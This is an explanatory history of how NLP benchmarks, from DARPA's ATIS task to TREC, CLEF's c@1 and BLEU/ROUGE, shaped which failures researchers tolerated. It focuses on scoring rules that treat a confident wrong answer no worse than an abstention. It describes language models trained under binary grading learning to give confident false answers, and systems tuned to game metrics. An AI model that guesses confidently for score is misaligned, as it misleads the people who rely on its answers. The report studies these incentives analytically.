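# How benchmark culture in natural language processing shaped which model failures researchers tolerated

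## What a benchmark is and how language research came to depend on it

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its programs transcribe speech, translate, search and summarise documents, answer questions and hold conversations as chatbots. Since the late 1980s, researchers have judged these programs mainly by their scores on shared tests. Each group runs its system on the same items, and a fixed rule turns the outputs into a score that the groups compare.

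This way of working has brought decades of measurable progress but left some faults uncorrected. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, still produce false statements in fluent, confident prose, although researchers have known about the problem for years. This may be partly because the models are trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation is sometimes false. The tests may also be partly responsible. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", developers gain no points by training a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. How much the tests explain depends on which failures lost points, and in which years.

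### The vocabulary of scores

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues describe a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. Put simply, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a system's outputs on them. For example, a benchmark might consist of 100 history questions, such as when the astronomer Johannes Kepler died (1630), along with an answer key and a scoring rule.

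The metric is the scoring rule, here the percentage of answers that match the key. Speech recognition has long used word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words the speaker said. A leaderboard is a public ranking by such scores, for instance system A with 71, system B with 68 and system C with 52. The highest published score, 71 in this example, is called the state of the art.

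Most systems can be scored in several ways. System A might score 85 on modern history and 40 on ancient, and a careful tester might also count how often it answers wrongly when it could have declined. The headline score is the one number people usually use to rank systems and quote results. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, explain its appeal with an example from document search. A search system can return documents it should have left out or miss documents it should have found, and its designers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Comparing two systems fairly therefore requires two curves, which may cross. Researchers combine both errors into a single figure, which makes a leaderboard easy to produce but hides which error a system is prone to. Church and Hestness add that leaderboards also rarely include error bars.

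An abstention is a refusal to answer, such as "I don't know when Kepler died." A confident error is a wrong answer with no sign of doubt, such as "Kepler died in 1632." "Possibly 1632, but I'm unsure" is just as wrong, but it warns the reader. Hallucination is a wider term that covers plausible false statements presented as fact and content that a source does not support, such as a date in a summary that does not appear in the article.

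Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system attaches 70% confidence to fifty of its answers, about thirty-five of them should be correct. A system that knows little history can still be well calibrated if it reports low confidence most of the time. A system that knows a great deal is poorly calibrated if it is sure of everything, including its mistakes. A metric that counts only right answers does not measure calibration.

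### The price of a wrong answer

Binary grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so that an abstention counts as a wrong answer. An error penalty takes points off for a wrong answer and leaves abstentions at 0. Call the penalty L, and let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. The expected score from answering is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

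Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p − L(1 − p) is greater than 0. Rearranged, the condition is p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even threshold. With L = 0 the threshold is zero, so the system should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With L = 1 it should be more than 50% sure before it answers, and with L = 3 more than 75%. A penalty of one third puts the threshold at 25%, the chance that a blind guess is right on a question with four options.

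The choice of L can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems correctly answer the same 60 questions out of 100. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses on all of them and gets 4 right.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always answers | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 | −44 |

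Under binary grading the guesser leads by four points, and a reader of the leaderboard would think it was the more knowledgeable system. Any penalty above one ninth of a point for each wrong answer puts the cautious system ahead. This arithmetic assumes that p can be estimated. A badly calibrated system can't use the threshold well, because it doesn't separate the 60 questions it can answer from the 40 it would have to guess.

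### A field without a yardstick

Early language research had few scores of any kind. In 1964 the American agencies that paid for machine translation, including the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency, set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. ALPAC (1966) found that no one had produced a machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that none was likely soon. It cited a test in which people read Russian physics papers in English translation. Those given raw machine output were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than those given human translations.

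The committee also wrote that the government had "no reliable way to measure the quality of translation", whether by a person or a machine, and this gap mattered more for later history. One member had to set up an experiment to supply a measure. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that practical methods for evaluating translations came first on the committee's list of recommended research.

The committee's own argument shows that it lacked a standard way to compare systems. It set recent machine output beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older sentences read better. Hutchins objects that the 1954 system was built only to translate a small, restricted set of sentences, while the later systems were given unprepared text. Because the builders of the 1954 system chose its sentences, the demonstration had misled people and the committee's comparison was unfair.

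In the samples, one system printed every meaning of an ambiguous Russian word and left the choice to the reader, so a list of seeds read "wheat, peas, onion/bow". This showed, crudely, where the translation was uncertain, but ALPAC counted it among the things that made the output tiresome to read.

Histories often oversimplify a little by crediting the report with ending American machine translation for some twenty years. Hutchins notes that a project at Wayne State University ran until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967) reported that the sponsoring agencies had already been losing faith and cutting funds for four or five years.

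Pierce then turned to speech recognition. In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, he compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He thought a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed obscurely, and nobody learned anything definite from it. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the researcher who led IBM's speech recognition work, Liberman judges that the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. Most American companies and universities retreated to small problems, such as recognising isolated words from a single speaker, or left the field.

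### The common task method

Researchers in a neighbouring field, character recognition, had already found a remedy in shared test data. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins its history of benchmarking with Highleyman and Kamentsky, two Bell Labs researchers who around 1960 had fifty people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Until then, each laboratory had tested its character-reading method on its own samples. One method had a published accuracy of 78.4%, but its accuracy was only 19.6% when Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced it and tested it on their cards. Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete than his data.

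Jelinek's group at IBM worked in a similar way from 1972, comparing algorithms on stable training and test sets with metrics that a computer could calculate. Liberman presents this as the answer to Pierce, because it made speech recognition an experiment. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a new speech programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), adopted the idea and made the research groups compete with one another. Liberman calls the result the common task method.

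DARPA typically set a task and a metric in advance, and every participating group received the same training material. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body with no competing system of its own, prepared test items that the groups had not seen and ran the evaluation. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* reports that by 1991 the tasks included transcribing spoken commands, answering spoken questions about air travel (the ATIS task) and filling in database entries from news reports. Machine translation was about to be added, and an important part of its first phase was to work out how to evaluate translations, which had been the first item on ALPAC's list.

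Potential buyers in government and researchers both disliked the idea at first. Church and Hestness record that the buyers repeated Pierce's jibe that nobody could turn water into gasoline, whatever they measured. Researchers said that the constant testing put them back in first grade. But Church (2017) says in *Emerging trends* that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

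Benchmarks protected sponsors against empty claims. A research group could no longer choose its own demonstration sentences, and an official with no training in linguistics could see whether this year's error rate was lower than last year's. Orr and Kang stress that funders no longer had to take an engineer's word that the work was on track. Steady improvement in scores also justified further funding during the many years when the technology had little commercial use.

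An automatic metric gave researchers a number they could improve every day without waiting for the official test. According to Church and Hestness, people who had objected to two evaluations a year began to evaluate themselves every hour. They would change something, rerun the test on practice data, keep the change if the score rose, and try again, a process engineers call hill climbing. Liberman credits it with letting a great many small improvements accumulate until speech recognition and translation became usable without any major breakthrough. Newcomers also benefited, because the task came with its data and a definition of success. Some groups joined without DARPA funding, including the telephone company AT&T, whose voluntary participation Wayne singled out in 1991.

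Liberman and Church took part in the revival they describe, and they present it as a success. Orr and Kang criticize benchmark culture, but they agree that the scores let sponsors and researchers work together despite distrusting each other. The method spread well beyond the agency that had imposed it. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later.

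### From score to behaviour

A score has no effect until somebody acts on it. People use scores to decide what to publish, how to train a system and which system to release, and each of these decisions can change how language programs behave.

Reviewers accept papers with good numbers, other groups copy the methods in those papers, and practices that don't raise scores die out. Church and Hestness remember that reviewers once favoured papers from their own school of thought, so the turn to numbers made reviewing fairer in one respect. But they fear it went too far, to the point where publication "depends on numbers and little else". Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, argue that chasing state-of-the-art results crowds out more promising work, including collaboration with other disciplines. These are the judgements of experienced insiders, who offer no counts. Other researchers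 later studied what authors and reviewers rewarded.

Training uses scores to adjust a system directly. In an early case, in 2003, the translation researcher Franz Och had a computer adjust a translation system's settings to raise its score on the standard metric. Church and Hestness recall that the proposal disturbed people, who expected the computer to find bad translations that happened to score well. But the method worked remarkably well. Language models now learn to predict text in pretraining, and in post-training developers make them into useful assistants, often by rewarding some outputs over others. The reward may come from checking outputs against an answer key or from a reward model, which is a second model trained on human preferences. If the check gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, so training favours guessing. Developers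 have then built the community's incentives into the training objective, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

A company with several candidate versions of a model can test them all and release the one with the best benchmark scores, even if scores played no part in training them. Outsiders cannot easily observe how much scores affect such decisions. Orr and Kang note that when Google launched its Gemini models, it reported results on more than fifty benchmarks and claimed the state of the art on thirty, which is better evidence of how a company advertises a model than of how it chose one. They also describe how the film-rental company Netflix decided against using the system that scored best in its own competition. Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in its recommendations and paid the winners in 2009, but never put their combination of 104 algorithms into service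 because the gain did not justify the engineering work.

### Known failures and tolerated ones

In this report, a failure is tolerated if it does not lower a system's headline score. Researchers may name the failure, deplore it and publish on it, but it is still tolerated as long as a system with the failure ranks as high as one without it.

Jack Godfrey observed that speech and language systems did much worse on sponsors' real problems than on academic tests, a well-documented difference known as "Godfrey's gap". Church and Hestness attribute much of it to the usual practice of drawing training and test items from the same source, which means that systems aren't tested on the unexpected input that real users produce. The failure was well known, and funding agencies paid for research on it, but a system that failed on unfamiliar material could still score well on a test that contained none.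 Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, add that evaluations tend to measure typical performance, so a rare but serious mistake has little effect on the average score.

A metric can also count errors without showing how they differ. By 2019, several companies had reported word error rates within the range of disagreement between human transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations. Church and Hestness doubted that the machines were as good as people, because computers make mistakes that no person would, and word error rate counts a baffling mistake the same as an understandable one.

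Confident errors under binary grading fit the definition exactly. A wrong date for Kepler's death and "I don't know" both score 0, even though the wrong date may do much more harm to someone who believes it. The common task method does not require this, since test designers can set L above zero. DARPA's own air-travel evaluations deducted points for wrong answers in the early 1990s.

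## Evaluations that penalised wrong answers, 1990 to 2011

In the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) task, people planned imaginary trips by talking to a computer, and NIST held back some of their recorded questions for testing. Each system had to turn a question into a search of a shared database, and a program compared the result with a reference answer. One version of the test used the recordings, and another used typed transcripts, which removed speech recognition errors from the comparison.

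The participants first expected to report the percentage of right answers and nothing else. But as Boisen and Bates explain in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, they came to see a significant difference between giving a wrong answer and giving none. They agreed on a special reply, "No Answer", so that a system could report that it lacked the information instead of guessing. They also agreed on a metric, the weighted error, which counted each wrong answer twice:

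weighted error = % unanswered + 2 × % wrong.

According to *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding*, by Hirschman, Bates and colleagues, the organisers penalised wrong answers because they believed that "at least in some applications, wrong answers might be worse" than no answer. *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task*, by Dahl, Bates and colleagues, dates the metric to the first official evaluation, in February 1991.

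Subtracting the weighted error from 100 gives the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong answers. Each wrong answer therefore loses one point, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Some leaderboards now use the same rule.

The penalty was large enough that a system could score worse by answering questions than by leaving them all unanswered. In *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program*, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues report the results of the November 1992 tests, in which INRS, a Canadian participant, entered an unfinished system. Working from transcripts, the system answered 317 of 674 questions correctly and 327 incorrectly, and left 30 unanswered, for a weighted error of 101.5%. In the speech test, its recogniser rejected every recording, so it answered nothing and had a weighted error of exactly 100%.

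The organisers also looked for ways a system could score points without understanding a question. At first a system could return extra columns of data to improve its chance of including the right one. After complaints, the graders set a maximum as well as a minimum for each answer and marked anything over the maximum as wrong. Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues, in *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results*, credit two SRI researchers with the procedure.

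Only database answers could be correct under these rules. If a system was in doubt and sensibly asked a clarifying question, such as "Which day do you want to fly?", the graders counted the question as a wrong answer. The system then lost twice as much as one that gave no answer. Hirschman and colleagues list this among the method's faults because they thought practical systems would need to ask such questions.

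### How one team set its threshold

SRI International, a research institute in California, designed a system to leave some questions unanswered in order to reduce the risk of wrong answers. Appelt and Jackson, in *SRI International Results February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test*, describe how it looked for phrases that could fill the slots of a template. "From Boston", for example, filled the slot for a flight's origin. The system then calculated the share of the question's words it had accounted for, and declined to answer if that share fell below a threshold.

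Appelt and Jackson chose the threshold according to how much risk of a wrong answer they could tolerate. They found that about 0.85 worked best for the evaluation. They typically used 0.5 when collecting data from people, because they thought an imperfect answer would hold a user's interest better than repeated failures to understand. These figures are shares of words, not probabilities, so 0.85 doesn't conflict with the 50% break-even threshold, since a template that accounts for 85% of the words in a question might be right only half the time.

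To reduce its weighted error, SRI also made its official entry refuse all further questions after a failure until the user clearly started afresh, since a system that misses one question may misread the follow-up. Appelt and Jackson called this a "ridiculous" way to treat a real user, but early trials had suggested that it would score best.

After the test they ran the system again with other settings. The table gives four of the results on 687 typed questions. The last column shows the scores under binary grading instead, calculated from their counts.

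| Setting | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Weighted error | Error under binary grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep answering after a failure | 554 | 72 | 61 | 29.8% | 19.4% |
| Official entry | 533 | 60 | 94 | 31.1% | 22.4% |
| Answer whenever any analysis is possible | 565 | 98 | 24 | 32.0% | 17.8% |
| Answer only on a perfect match | 480 | 38 | 169 | 35.7% | 30.1% |

So the ridiculous policy hadn't even helped, at least on this test set. In the third row, which matters more here, answering at every opportunity produced 38 more wrong answers than the official entry and a slightly worse weighted error. Under binary grading, the same setting would have come first, 4.6 points ahead of the official entry.

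Appelt and Jackson had expected the settings to make more difference to the weighted error. Most were within about two points of one another, and they warned that a different test set might reorder them. They saw this as an advantage, because a metric that is insensitive to answering strategy is better for comparing how much of the subject each system covers. They called it a fortunate accident, since the organisers had chosen the metric mainly for its intuitive appeal.

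A result from pattern recognition helps to explain why the scores were so close. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow studied machines that may decline to classify an item. Suppose a wrong answer costs Cₑ, a rejection costs Cᵣ and a right answer costs nothing. The best rule is to reject an item when its chance of being wrong exceeds

t = Cᵣ/Cₑ.

Changing t moves the machine along a curve, with more rejections at one end and more errors at the other. Chow showed that the slope of the curve at any point is −t, so if t is one half, rejecting ten more items removes about five errors and about five right answers.

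Under ATIS's penalties, t was one half. Near the best setting, the system was therefore about as likely to be right as wrong on the questions in dispute, and answering them made little difference to its score. SRI's counts fit this fairly well. Moving from the third row of the table to the official entry left 70 more questions unanswered, which removed 38 wrong answers and 32 right ones. Moving on to perfect matches left another 75 unanswered, but this removed only 22 wrong answers along with 53 right ones, and the weighted error rose.

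### How much worse is a wrong answer?

The weight of two was a guess about users, which two of the organisers later checked. Hirschman and Pao (1993), in *The cost of errors in a spoken language system*, studied how long people took to notice that a system had misunderstood them. In over 85% of cases they noticed in the next turn. The average was 1.25 turns with one system and 1.33 with another that presented its answers in the same way. It was lower, at 1.19, with a third system that gave different feedback, although that system misunderstood more sentences than the better of the first two.

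In a footnote to their account of the evaluation, Hirschman and colleagues reported that users of one system caught 90% of errors before asking their next question, and that only the remaining 10% delayed them by several turns. This suggested to them a weight for wrong answers of about 1.25 instead of 2. That weight lowers the error penalty to a quarter of a point and the break-even threshold from 50% to 20%.

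That estimate depends on how visible the errors were. Someone who asks for Tuesday flights and sees a list headed "Wednesday" can spot the mistake at once, but someone who asks when Kepler died and reads "1632" has no such clue. The harm done by a wrong answer in the air-travel task is therefore probably a poor guide to the harm done by one in a system that supplies facts the user can't check. Still, the study showed that designers could measure this harm instead of guessing it. *Modeling the Cost of Misunderstandings in the CMU Communicator Dialog System* (2001) later applied the idea to spoken dialogue, estimating from data how much harm different errors did and using the results to tune the component that decided how far to trust the recognised speech.

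### The penalty disappears

The weighted error lasted less than three years. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues write in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* that the programme manager at ARPA, as DARPA was then called, had "reconsidered" the double weight. In the tests of December 1993, an unanswered question counted the same as a wrong answer. Dahl and colleagues call this the main change of the year, but neither group gives the manager's reason. The lower estimate from the user study may have influenced the decision, but no source connects the two.

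The teams adjusted quickly. In their report on the 1993 tests, Pallett and colleagues observe that the new policy appeared to have changed most developers' strategies, and that systems now rarely used "No Answer". The change is clearest at BBN, the company where Boisen and Bates worked. On typed questions in November 1992, its system answered 85.0% correctly and 7.0% wrongly, and gave no answer to 8.0%. A year later, its better system answered 85.3% correctly and 14.6% wrongly, and left only one of 773 questions unanswered.

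The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) speech system left 58 of 674 questions unanswered in 1992, but answered all 773 in 1993. Its share of wrong answers rose from 10.5% to 14.2%, although its share of right answers also rose, from 80.9% to 85.8%.

Other changes confound this comparison. The 1993 questions came from a database of 46 cities instead of 11, more of them depended on earlier questions in the conversation, and the teams had spent a year changing their systems. Harder questions might explain some of the extra errors, but not why BBN and MIT almost stopped abstaining, since a cautious system should abstain more often on a harder test.

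Some teams, mainly those taking part without ARPA money, continued to abstain. Unisys left 172 of the 773 typed questions unanswered, although abstaining no longer helped its score. The NIST authors suspected that volunteers generally put less effort into the tests, so Unisys may have done less tuning for the new rule. The best system, from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), answered every question in the speech test. In *Recent Improvements in the CMU Spoken Language Understanding System*, Ward and Issar describe only two scoring categories, correct and incorrect.

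### Questions with no answer

NIST's next large test of question answering began in 1999 as part of its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Systems searched a collection of news articles for short factual answers. In the first two years, every question had an answer in the collection. From 2001, some questions had none, and the correct response to those was "NIL".

A NIL response is a claim that the collection contains no answer, rather than an abstention, so a system that returned NIL for a question with an answer was wrong. Suppose a system estimates a 20% chance that its best guess is right and a 10% chance that the collection contains no answer. If only right responses score, it should guess, even though by its own estimate the guess is 80% likely to be wrong. With NIL questions, systems were therefore penalised for one kind of confident error, inventing an answer where there was none,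 but they got no credit for expressing uncertainty.

In 2002 the organisers tried a different way to reward self-knowledge. Each system gave one response to each of 500 questions and then put its responses in order, from the one it trusted most to the one it trusted least. The confidence-weighted score looks at the first response, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. It calculates the share correct each time and averages the results. For Q questions,

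score = (1/Q) × the sum, for i from 1 to Q, of (number correct among the first i)/i.

A system that answers two of four questions correctly has a plain accuracy of 0.50, whatever the order of its answers. If the right answers come first, the shares correct after each question are 1/1, 2/2, 2/3 and 2/4, which average about 0.79. If the right answers come last, the shares are 0/1, 0/2, 1/3 and 2/4, which average about 0.21.

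Right answers near the top of the list therefore add the most to the score. With 500 questions, a right answer in first place adds about 0.0136, while one in last place adds 0.000004. A system that was sure of a wrong answer and ranked it near the top lost a place where a right answer would have added far more than it would lower down.

But the scoring still gave systems no incentive to leave a question blank. A wrong answer at the bottom of the list scored no worse than a blank, so the best policy was to answer every question and rank the wildest guesses last. The score also did not measure calibration. A system that assigned 99% confidence to its best answer and 90% to its worst got the same score as one that assigned 60% and 5%, if both ranked the same answers in the same order. A user who saw only one answer would not have known how far to trust it.

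Ellen Voorhees, who ran the track, examined the reliability of the new test in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003). She found that comparisons between systems were stable, and estimated how large a difference in scores was needed to call one system better with confidence. Nothing in the study suggests that the organisers had to drop the measure because it was too erratic.

The organisers nevertheless dropped the confidence-based score in 2003, when the main task combined three types of question. Short factual questions were again scored by plain accuracy, while list and definition questions had separate measures that balanced completeness against unwanted material. The overall score was a weighted average of the three, with half the weight on factual questions. The organisers may have dropped the earlier score because a single ranking by confidence would have been awkward to fit into this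 scheme, though this is conjecture. NIL questions stayed, but a wrong answer again counted the same whatever confidence the system had assigned to it.

### Credit for leaving a question blank

The idea returned in Europe in 2009, when the Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF) began using a measure called c@1 in its question-answering tests. Anselmo Peñas and Álvaro Rodrigo argued for c@1 in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* (2011), writing that the field had no commonly accepted way to score a system that declined to answer, despite several earlier attempts.

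Their measure takes nothing off for a wrong answer. Instead it gives partial credit for a blank, equal to the system's share of right answers over the whole test. With n questions,

c@1 = (right + unanswered × right/n)/n.

A system with 50 right and 50 wrong answers out of 100 scores 0.50. If it leaves 30 of the wrong ones blank, it scores (50 + 30 × 0.5)/100, or 0.65. A system that leaves everything blank scores zero, because the credit for blanks depends on the proportion of right answers. This prevents results like that of INRS in 1992, when a system that answered nothing would have outscored one with 317 right answers.

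The break-even threshold now depends on the system. Suppose it has R right answers and U blanks, and is wondering whether to fill in one of the blanks. The answer raises the expected number right by p but gives up the credit for one blank. A little algebra shows that answering pays when

p > R/(n + U − 1).

The system with 50 right answers and 30 blanks should answer a question only when its chance of being right is above 50/129, or about 39%. The threshold is about 8% for a weak system with 10 right and 30 blanks, and about 73% for a strong one with 80 right and 10 blanks.

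So c@1 rewards caution most in the best systems. There is some logic to this, since a strong system's blanks would have been right more often. But it is odd from a user's point of view, because a false answer does the same harm whichever system gives it, and c@1 encourages a weak system to offer answers that are wrong nine times out of ten. Peñas and Rodrigo wanted a simple measure that anyone used to accuracy could follow, and that rewarded a system for keeping its right answers and replacing some of its wrong ones with blanks. They also tested how well c@1 separated systems and how stable its rankings were, and found a good balance between the two.

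### Misses and false alarms

In speaker recognition, NIST has put a price on each kind of error since its regular evaluations began in 1996. The task is to decide whether a particular person is talking in a recording. A program can miss the person, or it can raise a false alarm about somebody else. NIST combines the two in a detection cost function:

cost = C(miss) × P(miss) × P(target) + C(false alarm) × P(false alarm) × (1 − P(target)).

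P(miss) is the share of the target speaker's recordings that the program rejects, and P(false alarm) is the share of other people's recordings that it accepts. P(target) is the assumed probability that a recording in actual use comes from the target speaker. For many years NIST gave a miss a weight of 10 and a false alarm a weight of 1, and set P(target) at 1%.

A program that misses 10% of targets and raises false alarms on 2% of other speakers would have a cost of 0.010 + 0.0198, or about 0.030. One that misses 20% but raises false alarms on only 0.5% would have a cost of 0.020 + 0.005, or 0.025. The second program would rank higher despite missing twice as many targets, because other speakers are so much more common.

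Developers must set their programs' thresholds before they see the results. NIST reports both the cost of each program's actual decisions and the lowest cost that any threshold would have given. The gap between the two shows how badly the developer misjudged the program's confidence. The weighted error and c@1 distinguish less clearly between how well a system can do the task and how well its confidence was judged.

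### Why the price lasted in one field

NIST ran all the American tests described here, so unfamiliarity with penalties for errors can't explain the difference. Mark Przybocki, who helped write the report on the 1993 air-travel tests, later helped run the speaker evaluations.

Few reasons were documented, so any fuller explanation is conjecture. The reports on the air-travel task don't explain why the double weight ended, and Peñas and Rodrigo recorded only that question answering still lacked an agreed measure in 2011.

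Difficulty in agreeing on penalties need not stop an evaluation from using them, as speaker recognition shows. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong flight list that the user spots immediately does little harm, while a wrong drug dose could do a great deal. A general question-answering test has no single user in mind, whereas a sponsor of speaker recognition can more easily say how much a missed target or a false alarm matters. But the speaker community's penalties were also conventions, and NIST kept penalising errors even as it changed the penalties sharply. In 2010 it gave the two errors equal weight in the main test and cut P(target) to 0.1%. Before the change, a program needed evidence of about 10 to 1 in favour of a match before accepting it, and afterwards about 1,000 to 1.

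A better explanation may be that plain accuracy was a usable measure for question answering but not for detection. If the target speaks in one recording out of a hundred, a program that always answers "somebody else" is 99% accurate and useless, so the designers of a detection test have to weigh missed targets against false alarms. On a test of short factual questions, no single repeated answer scores well. The system with the most right answers usually has the most knowledge, so a table of percentages looks complete without a column for wrong answers.

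## Word-overlap scores and invented content in generated text, from 2002

Two good translators will word the same sentence differently, so a program can't mark a translation against an answer key, the way NIST's program could mark a list of flights. From 2002, researchers instead counted the words and phrases that a system's output shared with a version a person had written. These counts were easy to compute, and they became the headline scores for machine translation, summarisation and image captioning. But they measured how closely a text resembled the human version, so a text could score well while stating something false.

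### How BLEU and ROUGE work

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, short for bilingual evaluation understudy, in 2002. It compares a translation with one or more reference translations by counting the runs of one to four words, called n-grams, that they share. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the fraction of the translation's n-grams that also occur in a reference. BLEU clips the number of matches, so "profit profit profit" gets credit for only one "profit" if the reference contains the word once.

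The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 when the output's word count, c, is greater than the reference's, r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without it, a system could score well by printing only a few high-confidence words. Scores run from 0 to 1, though most papers multiply them by 100 and report them as points.

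ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin and Eduard Hovy developed in 2003, applies the same idea to summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of consecutive words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Papers usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of the output that matches the reference with the share of the reference that the output covers. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) note in *Faithful to the Original* that ROUGE had been the standard metric since 2004 at the Document Understanding Conference, a series of shared tests for summarisation systems.

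If the reference is "The company did not report a profit in 2019 ." and a system drops only the word "not", all nine words of its output match the reference, counting the full stop as a word and ignoring capitals. So do 7 of its 8 two-word sequences, 5 of its 7 three-word sequences and 3 of its 6 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these four proportions is about 0.75. Multiplying it by a brevity penalty of about 0.89, because the output is one word short, gives a BLEU score of 0.67 for a sentence with the opposite meaning.

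"In 2019 the firm made no profit ." is a faithful version, but it shares only five words and one pair with the reference. It has no matching run of three, and because BLEU multiplies the match rates for each run length, that one zero makes the whole score zero. People who score single sentences often avoid this by smoothing, which means adding a small amount to the counts. A full test set rarely scores zero because BLEU pools the counts from all the sentences, but this sentence would still add few matches to the total. The table gives scores for these and three other outputs.

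| Output | Compared with the reference | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company did report a profit in 2019 . | Opposite meaning | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| In 2019 the firm made no profit . | Same meaning | 0 | 0.56 |
| The company did not report a profit during 2019 . | Same meaning | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| The company did not report a profit in 2018 . | Wrong year | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| The company did not report a profit . | Year left out | 0.68 | 0.89 |

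Changing "in" to "during" lowers the BLEU score more than getting the year wrong, because it breaks up more of the matching runs of words. The last two rows are more relevant to confident errors. Binary grading gives a wrong answer and a blank the same score, but here the sentence with the wrong year scores 0.78 and the sentence with no year scores 0.68. Without the brevity penalty, the sentence with no year would have scored 0.87. BLEU calculates that penalty over the whole test set, so a system could offset an omission with longer output elsewhere, but a system that left out every detail it doubted would produce short output throughout.

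### Objections with little effect

The new metrics supplied the routine measure of translation quality that ALPAC had found missing. A laboratory needed human translators only once, to write the references. Papineni and colleagues had shown that BLEU ranked five Chinese-to-English systems much as human judges did.

In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn complained in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* that conference papers routinely claimed improvements based on BLEU scores without showing a single translation. To show how many bad translations could score the same as a good one, they took an 18-word machine translation about a man boarding a plane to Miami and cut it wherever a pair of neighbouring words appeared in no reference translation. The pieces could go in any of 40,320 orders without lowering the score. For some longer sentences, the number of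 such orders exceeded 10⁷³.

Two words in the Miami sentence, "when" and "taken", appeared in none of the references. Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed out that replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not have changed the BLEU score. BLEU penalizes an unmatched word equally whether it is a reasonable synonym or an invention, so it gives developers no particular reason to remove inventions.

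In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, human judges ranked first an entry that BLEU ranked sixth. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and tidying the result. The other six entries all came from statistical systems of the same type, and most of their builders had tuned them to raise BLEU. BLEU scores accounted for 87% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning was preserved across those six entries, but only 14% when the human-assisted entry was included. In a further test, three judges rated the output of Systran, an older system based on hand-written rules, well above that of a statistical system with a slightly higher BLEU score.

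Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought the metric suitable for tracking changes to one system, comparing similar systems and tuning settings. They advised against using it to compare very different kinds of system or to look for improvements that affect only a few sentences in a test. Fixing an occasional invented sentence is an improvement of this last kind, since it would hardly change the total score.

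In 2018, Ehud Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* collected 284 published correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. Reiter treated BLEU like a laboratory measurement that doctors use as a stand-in for a patient's health, which is useful only if it reliably predicts that health. He classed correlations of at least 0.70 as medium and at least 0.85 as high. Most correlations were medium or high when BLEU compared whole translation systems, but they were poor for single texts and for systems that write text from data.

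Even for translation, BLEU's correlation with human rankings varied widely. In the yearly evaluations organised by WMT, the field's main translation conference, the correlation for German-to-English systems was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English-to-German systems it was −0.43 in 2009, so BLEU tended to give higher scores to the systems that people ranked lower. Reiter concluded that researchers could use BLEU to reject bad ideas during development, but should not use it as the main evidence for a published claim.

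*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them. In 74.3%, translation quality was judged by BLEU alone, without another metric or human evaluation, and that share reached 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics, generally with evidence that they agreed better with human judges than BLEU did. Yet 89% of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences surveyed, apart from the papers that introduced them.

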